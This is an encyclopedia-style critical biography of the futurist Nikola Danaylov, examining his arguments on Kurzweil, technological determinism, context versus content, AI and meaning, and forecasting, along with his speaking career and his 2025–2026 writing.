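In 2026 Danaylov applied the same distinction between means and ends to Kurzweil. *The Singularity Is Near* divides the history of the universe into six epochs by where information resides. In the first four, it resides in the structure of atoms, then in DNA, then in brains, then in the designs of technology. In the fifth, human intelligence merges with its technology. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth until it saturates the matter and energy around it, and "the universe wakes up".

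In *The Singularity Is a Story, Not a Prison*, Danaylov (2026) calls this "creationism in scientific clothing", although he also calls Kurzweil a genius and a humble man. He says the epochs offer a religious kind of heaven and treat humanity as the chosen species. He objects most to their teleology, which means explaining something by an end or purpose it is said to move towards. A knife has a purpose, so a blunt knife is a bad knife. If intelligence has a purpose too, anyone who wants a different future counts as defective. He told Philosophy Portal that real evolution is a branching tree of experiments with no final point, and that its variety lets life survive when one branch fails.

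Kurzweil's own text supports part of this and already has the religious tone that Danaylov describes. In the epilogue of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil responds to the familiar view that science keeps demoting humanity by arguing that "we are central, after all", because human brains and thumbs started technological evolution. Elsewhere in the book, he writes that evolution moves towards something like the traditional idea of God without ever reaching it.

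"Creationism" is still the wrong word. Creationists believe that a mind planned the world, while in Kurzweil's scheme minds don't appear until the third epoch, and nobody planned them. His explanation is an ordinary causal one, in which each epoch supplies the tools that build the next. A trend doesn't need a purpose, just as rivers reach the sea without aiming for it. A forecast that resembles religion can also be true, as when vaccination provided the protection from smallpox that people had prayed for over centuries.

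The branching tree is also a weaker objection than it looks, because many branches can share a trend. Evolution has no goal, yet eyes evolved independently many times because seeing is useful in many places. Kurzweil makes a similar point about technology by comparing it to a gas, whose molecules move unpredictably while its temperature and pressure follow simple laws. Danaylov's objection does apply to the sixth epoch. Bacteria survived after brains appeared, but a universe saturated with one kind of intelligence leaves little room for other branches. His point about survival is a reason not to want a single path, so it holds whether or not Kurzweil's forecast is right.

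Danaylov's interview with the historian Ada Palmer contains another good argument, though he uses it only against the idea of inevitable progress in general. Palmer shows that political scientists, economists and art historians date the Renaissance differently because each group is looking for the birth of something different. Kurzweil also applied his epochs afterwards, and the story he found in history depended on his choice to sort it by information processing. A biologist who sorted it by the number of species would get different periods, and the recent ones would look much less like progress.

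### The same machines on both sides

Danaylov also criticizes the belief, which he attributes to Silicon Valley, that technological progress is unstoppable. He calls this belief a "prison" rather than a prediction, and says that if it were true, people might as well watch Netflix, drink beer and eat pizza.

Ancient philosophers called this the idle argument. It holds that if fate has already settled whether a sick man will recover, he has no reason to call a doctor. The Stoic Chrysippus replied that the man may be fated to recover *because* he calls the doctor. Similarly, a technology might be certain to arrive even though its effects depend on what people do beforehand. Danaylov is right that the belief can make people passive, which is a reason to dislike it but doesn't show that it is false.

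His evidence comes from Bulgaria. East and West both had trains, cars and spaceships but built very different societies with them. In the 1930s and 1940s, Europe had fascism, communism and capitalist democracy, all with much the same machines. He concludes that the speed of technology, and especially its direction, follows no law, and that the big choices are ethical and therefore political.

The comparison is good evidence against one kind of determinism, the idea that technology fixes politics, because countries with similar technology had different governments. But it concerns only what people did with machines they already had. It doesn't show that anyone could have prevented those machines from being built, and if anything it suggests that no one could, since governments that agreed on almost nothing all built rockets and computers. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years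 after the United States, and Bulgaria manufactured copies of the Apple II.

Kurzweil's position is also less fatalistic than the one Danaylov attacks. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he argues that only a worldwide totalitarian state could stop genetics, nanotechnology and robotics altogether, and that broad bans would drive the work underground. But he accepts narrower limits, such as not building machines that can copy themselves in the wild, and he points to the safety guidelines that biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s. Both men think people can steer technology, but they disagree about how much of it a society can refuse.

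To show that a society can refuse a great deal, Danaylov would need cases in which people could have built something and chose not to. One is human cloning, which many countries ban and nobody is known to have done. But a cloned baby gives a government no advantage over its rivals, whereas an atomic bomb does, and military AI looks more like the bomb in this respect. Danaylov himself made much the same argument in his 2009 series on military robots.

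## Keynote speaking, consulting and current work

Danaylov is also a paid keynote speaker and consultant on technology for companies and professional associations. He works as a futurist, though he dislikes the word, and he refuses to predict the future, which most clients expect a futurist to do.

### Talks and clients

He gives keynotes of 30 to 90 minutes, moderates panels and conducts interviews on stage, in person or online. He sets his fee for each event and does not publish it. Singularity Weblog's *Nikola Danaylov Speaker Information* lists four sample talks. *Conversations with the Future*, named after his book, is about "future shock", or too much change in too short a time. In *Leaders Tell Unreasonable Stories* he urges managers to "pick a fight worth picking" and build a story around it. In *How to Be a Futurist* he argues against prediction, and in *The Context Effect* he uses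 the circus as a metaphor to explain how context gives information meaning.

The clients he lists include Dell, KPMG, TD Bank, the Canadian Institute of Actuaries and Singularity University, whose business model he attacked in Rotterdam. The list is promotional and gives no dates or topics. Siemens appears as a client elsewhere on the same page but not in the list.

The testimonials are promotional too, but some describe actual events. Julielynn Wong, a physician, recalls a talk to 90 medical professionals at the Ontario Medical Association, some of whom kept asking questions until the cleaners wanted everyone out. Speakers Bureau of Canada, which handles Danaylov's bookings, quotes a marketing director at Cochlear, a maker of hearing implants, who says that Danaylov opened the company's 2020 Emerging Markets Meeting, where "we – his audience gave birth to our own ideas". The director had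 either taken in Danaylov's own image of the midwife or borrowed his wording.

Danaylov has posted several other talks himself. In May 2017 he was a keynote speaker at DES, a digital business congress in Madrid. He forgot about it until a fan found a 12-minute video interview, which he posted as *We're All Truck Drivers Now* (Danaylov, 2017). It covers technological unemployment, among other subjects. In September 2025 he opened the St. John's International Circus Fest with *The World's a Circus* (Danaylov, 2025), and the next month he gave a 20-minute online keynote for VSIM 25, an event in Ravda, Bulgaria. In both talks he argued for context over content and for teaching the arts alongside science and engineering. He also posted his closing speech at a 2019 Toronto meetup called Dark Futures, which he introduced with the words "Not my finest speech".

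### What the consultant does

Danaylov explained his consulting to Philosophy Portal with a saying about sailors. A pessimist complains about the wind, an optimist expects it to change, and a realist adjusts the sails. He said he helps clients use changes they cannot stop to reach goals they have chosen. When the interviewer asked what results this work has had, Danaylov named no client or outcome, so his answer doesn't show whether the work succeeds.

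In *The Futurist Red Flag* (Socrates, 2026), he argues that executives who hire a futurist to think about the future for them have already failed. He says executives who buy forecasts stop imagining futures for themselves, just as people who rely on GPS lose their sense of direction. That can happen, but buying a forecast doesn't have to replace thought, since a farmer who reads the weather forecast still has to decide when to harvest.

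He also gives clients some ways to tell whether they are using a futurist well. One is that they should leave with more questions than they brought, but this is a weak test because a confusing talk has the same effect. A better one is that they should be able to name something they don't know now and would want to know in a year.

### Technology as the "how"

The motto at the foot of Danaylov's website is that technology is the how, not the why or the what. He means that people have to supply the purpose their tools serve, and that better tools do more damage when that purpose is bad.

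He made the case at length in *Technology Reveals Who We Are, Not the Future*, an online keynote for a corporate client in 2021. He begins with California, which has many billionaires and advanced technology companies. When he drove through it in 2016, he saw homeless camps in Los Angeles, and he later read that perhaps one in four Californians was at or below the poverty line after accounting for the cost of living. He concludes that technology is necessary but not sufficient. California is good evidence for that modest claim, since a state can have a large software industry and still not build enough houses.

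He then calls technology a magnifying mirror that shows people a larger version of what they already are, so trying to fix society by fixing its gadgets is like polishing a mirror because you dislike your face. His example of how this goes wrong is plastic. It began as a "magic" material, then people made nearly everything from it, and now they produce a million plastic water bottles a minute and recycle at most 9 percent of them.

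Danaylov supports the motto by pointing out that "technology" comes from Greek words for craft and speech, which he takes to show that technology concerns only how people do things. But the word's origin does not settle what technology is, and tools often change what people want. Few people wanted to check messages a hundred times a day before they had phones that let them. Danaylov partly accepts this. In 2021 he said that the mirror adds its own biases, and in *NOT Logic, BIOLogic* (Danaylov, 2026) he grants that "technology is never neutral clay". The motto works better as advice to decide on a purpose first than as a description of how purposes arise.

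### The Context Effect

Danaylov uses the term "Context Effect" for the claim that the story around a fact determines its meaning and value more than the fact itself does. He came up with it after hearing someone end a podcast interview with the cliché "content is king", which annoyed him so much that he made a presentation arguing against it.

In a four-minute version that he posted in July 2024, Danaylov makes a ring with his thumb and forefinger, a gesture that means "OK" in Canada but is an insult in Brazil. As a business example, he says Steve Jobs changed the context of what a phone is with the iPhone. He also describes an experiment by the writer Rob Walker, who bought 200 second-hand trinkets for a couple of hundred dollars, had 200 authors write a story for each, and sold them for $8,000, about 40 times what he had paid.

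The gesture is a good example because the hand is the same in both countries and only the convention differs. The iPhone is a poor example because Jobs had a new object, with a touchscreen and a proper web browser, as well as a new story about phones. If he had told that story about an ordinary 2007 handset, few people would remember it. Walker's sale is ambiguous too, because the stories were by published authors and buyers may have paid for the writing.

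Psychology offers better evidence than any of these. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that changing only the description of the results could reverse the majority's choice between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. When they described the results as lives saved, 72 percent chose to save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, but only 22 percent chose the certain option when they described the same results as deaths.

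That shows context matters a great deal, but Danaylov says it matters more than content. Testing his claim would require varying the facts as well as the wording. If the certain option saved only two people, it would probably lose under either description. Whether context or content matters more depends on how much each one changes.

### What machines borrow

Danaylov uses context to distinguish people from AI. He told Philosophy Portal that AI systems can process enormous amounts of data but don't understand what it means until they get a framework from people, through prompts and through reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for some outputs and not others. He qualified this with "at least so far", but his summary of *Nikola Danaylov Keynote at VSIM 25* (Socrates, 2025) says without that qualification that AI "cannot create meaning".

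AI-made mathematics is good evidence that AI systems can originate something, even though it is mostly true that they get their values from people, who write the training text and choose what to reward. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch made progress on the cap set problem, which asks how many points someone can choose from a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. FunSearch had a language model write short programs and kept the ones that scored best. In eight dimensions, it found a set of 512 points, where the largest known before had 496. In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs when applied twice.

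People had chosen both problems and decided how to score each attempt, so Danaylov can still say that the machines borrowed their goals and their sense of signal and noise. But the systems found solutions that people had not supplied. He also said in 2024 that in business low value is about content, which AI will produce, while high value is about context. A new mathematical result doesn't fit that division, because it is content but not of low value.

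His best reply is in *There Is No Formula* (Danaylov, 2026), where he separates complicated problems from complex ones. Complicated problems, such as protein folding, can be solved with enough computation. Complex ones, such as love, art and facing death, "can only be lived". Mathematics could belong with the complicated problems. But his distinction is confusing because he calls orbital mechanics complicated, then illustrates complexity with the three-body problem, which is part of orbital mechanics. That problem has no simple general formula, yet computers can calculate the three bodies' paths well enough to steer spacecraft.

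Danaylov gives a more dramatic example in *NOT Logic, BIOLogic*. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a computer warning of five incoming American missiles and judged it false, because a real first strike would have involved hundreds. Danaylov says Petrov supplied the context that the machine lacked. That is true, but the context was a fact about how nuclear wars would start, which a programmer could have added to the system. The story shows that a machine with too little information needs a better-informed supervisor.

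In the same essay, he makes what he calls a "falsifiable wager" that if a machine ever decides for itself what matters, without borrowing anything from living beings, it will stop being a tool and become a new branch of evolution. He sets no date and never says whether he expects this to happen, so there is little to falsify. No human meets this standard either, since children borrow their language and most of their values from other people, yet they grow up to have purposes of their own.

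### *ReWriting the Human Story*

Danaylov worked out many of these ideas in *ReWriting the Human Story*, a series of chapters he published online in 2021 and also released as podcast episodes. Its thesis is that the stories people tell themselves determine their future. Separate chapters cover technology, AI, politics and other subjects.

Mind Matters praised the technology chapter, in which Danaylov advises people to spend more effort on improving themselves than on improving their tools, but was much more critical of the AI chapter. *Danaylov: Right on Technology, Wrong on AI* calls his confidence in superintelligent AI "exaggerated", and the site suggested that he apply his own advice about technology to his predictions about AI.

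Mind Matters belongs to the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Supporters of intelligent design believe that mind could not have come from unguided matter, so they have a reason to doubt thinking machines whatever the evidence. Their argument could still be right, and it was reasonable in 2021, two years before FunSearch's result. As of December 2026, it is much less convincing about technical reasoning. It is stronger against the idea of a machine that surpasses people at everything, because mathematical results are often easy to check, and success at mathematics doesn't guarantee success at running a school or ending a war.

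Danaylov's views have moved closer to those of his critics, who faulted him in 2021 for expecting too much of machines. By 2025 he was telling audiences that machines cannot create meaning.

His views on the dangers of AI have changed less. In his 2021 keynote he said the threat came from people, the "intelligence" in artificial intelligence, and that those who warned of an existential threat from AI misunderstood or misrepresented the problem. He cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned racist within 12 hours of its public release. In 2026 he still called humans the smarter species, but only as long as they control the context. He said "we are in trouble" if they lose it, which is close to the warning he had dismissed.

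### Futurism without prediction

Danaylov's case against forecasting depends on a distinction, popularised by the historian Yuval Noah Harari, between "level 1" chaotic systems such as the weather, which do not react to forecasts about them, and "level 2" systems such as markets and politics, which do. In *How to Be a Futurist*, a 2021 keynote, Danaylov imagines a program that predicts tomorrow's oil price perfectly. When traders learn of the prediction, they act on it, the price moves, and the prediction fails. He also classes revolutions as level 2, arguing that a predictable revolution never succeeds.

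Publishing a forecast can make it wrong, but it doesn't have to, as the economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954. Suppose that when a pollster predicts *p* percent of the vote for a candidate, the candidate gets 70 − *p*/4 percent because confident supporters stay at home. A forecast of 60 then produces a result of 55, but a forecast of 56 produces a result of 56. At least one accurate forecast like this exists as long as the result changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. Finding it requires knowing how people will react, which is hard in the same way as most forecasting. Most forecasts also reach too few people to change anything.

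He also cites physics, where observing a particle disturbs it, and chaos theory as evidence that the future is open, but neither helps his case much. Traders react to forecasts because they read them, which has nothing to do with quantum mechanics. The standard equations of chaos theory are deterministic, and the systems they describe are unpredictable because tiny measurement errors grow.

Danaylov uses prediction in practice, although he says "good futurists don't make predictions". In the same keynote, he recommends scenarios based on likelihood and timelines "to estimate when these expected impacts will occur", which are forecasts. In his favourite business story, Kodak and Fujifilm both saw digital photography coming. Kodak tried to become a digital imaging company and went bankrupt in 2012, while Fujifilm expected a much bigger change and used its film chemistry to move into cosmetics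 and healthcare. On his account, Fujifilm won because it better predicted what was coming.

He repeated the argument in *Futurists Don't Have Crystal Balls. They Have Mirrors* (Danaylov, 2026), listing failed predictions. Elon Musk has promised fully self-driving cars "next year" every year since 2015. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, but radiology now has a severe labour shortage. Danaylov adds that the political scientist Philip Tetlock studied 28,000 expert forecasts and found the average expert about as accurate as a dart-throwing chimpanzee.

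Danaylov leaves out Tetlock's later finding, from forecasting tournaments that began in 2011, that some people consistently beat the rest and that training and practice improve accuracy. He even claims Tetlock's idea of "calibration" for himself because he has changed his mind in public. But calibration means that events a forecaster calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time, so it requires making forecasts.

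Scoring forecasts can also show whether they tend to err in one direction. If most forecasters turned out to have expected too little progress in AI, Danaylov could fairly say that this shows how bad they are, but they could also correct the error by predicting faster progress. The correction might not last, because a single burst of progress could have caused all the errors, and the next surprise could be in the opposite direction. Forecasters can find out only by continuing to make and score forecasts.

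A guest on Danaylov's own podcast had already challenged this view. According to the notes to *John Smart* (Socrates, 2022), Danaylov and Smart, who teaches foresight, discussed how people can predict the future as well as create it, but resist the idea because of a bias towards freedom. Danaylov chose as his favourite quotation a passage in which Smart warns against models of the future that are too free or too determined.

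His commercial argument is stronger. Speakers profit from confidence, and by the time a prediction fails they have moved on to other events. That is a good reason to demand a speaker's record of predictions, but a speaker who never predicts has none to show. Danaylov admits that his essay is a confident pitch by a futurist who wants bookings, and he invites readers to send him any dated prediction he has sold. He also warns clients about speakers whose biographies mention no past mistakes or changes of mind, but his own full biography on Singularity Weblog mentions none. It says that his time at Singularity University deepened his focus on exponential technologies and leaves out his later attack on the university.

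### Work in 2025 and 2026

Danaylov's recent writing is more directly political. In *Above the Law* (Socrates, 2025), he attacked a proposal in the US Congress to stop states regulating AI for ten years. He accused Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft of backing it after technology leaders had publicly asked for regulation. The companies wanted to avoid different rules in each state, which do add costs for anyone who sells a product in all fifty. Danaylov answered that the ban would leave nobody accountable when, for example, a health app gave dangerous advice. He overstated this, because the proposal allowed general laws that did not single out AI. But he was right that it would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal standard.

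The Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1. Danaylov updated the essay in December 2025, after President Trump ordered a federal task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. He saw these measures as another way to achieve the ban's aim.

Danaylov still hosts the podcast, and more of his guests study stories or criticise Silicon Valley than in its early years. Singularity Weblog's *Singularity Podcast* lists 2025 interviews with Angus Fletcher, who argues that AI will never replace human "storythinking", and with Adam Becker on the technology industry's myths about the future. In November, according to Play Podcasts, Danaylov interviewed Eve Poole, a theologian who wants to programme humanity into AI. He has also interviewed optimists. Jad Tarifi of Integral AI appeared twice, first to say that all the ingredients for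 artificial general intelligence now existed. In 2026 Peter Leyden forecast a "great progression" over the next 25 years. The newest episode on Singularity Weblog's *Podcasts* is with Julia Lampert, a futurist who writes about how people, businesses and nations should redesign themselves around AI.

In March 2026 he published *Why I Cancelled ChatGPT and Switched to Claude* (Socrates, 2026), in which he said he had switched because of the companies' values, not their technology. By his account, Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its AI for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI made a deal within hours. He had long been concerned about such weapons, having written his graduate work on machines that decide whom to kill. He also objected to a $25 million political donation by OpenAI's president and his wife, to the company's plans for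 advertising, and to reports of users losing touch with reality. He urged readers to cancel too, arguing that a visible loss of customers would warn other companies.

The post is a clear case of choosing a tool by its maker's "why". But Danaylov doesn't quote the terms of OpenAI's agreement, so he hasn't shown that the company accepted exactly what Anthropic refused. He also cites OpenAI's estimate that roughly half a million weekly users show signs of mania or psychosis. Some of its hundreds of millions of users would have these conditions anyway, so the figure alone is not enough to determine how many the chatbot harmed.

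Philosophy Portal scheduled the online course Singularity Summer for July and August 2026. Danaylov was to teach it with Thomas Hamelryck, a professor who works on machine learning. Hamelryck would spend the first four weeks on how the technology works and misconceptions about it, and Danaylov would spend the next four on the stories that give it meaning, including those of capitalism and politics. Danaylov said he wanted students to be able to choose their own "lens" and change it whenever they liked.

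Danaylov published *NOT Logic, BIOLogic*, subtitled "Why the AI Revolution Will Birth a Neo-Romanticism", on 7 August. He argues that, just as the Romantics responded to the Enlightenment's faith in reason, a new Romanticism will respond to the AI revolution by valuing intelligence that is embodied, mortal and emotional. He anticipates the objection that this is a prophecy of his own, writing "I am not predicting the neo-Romantics. I am recruiting them", although the subtitle does predict them.
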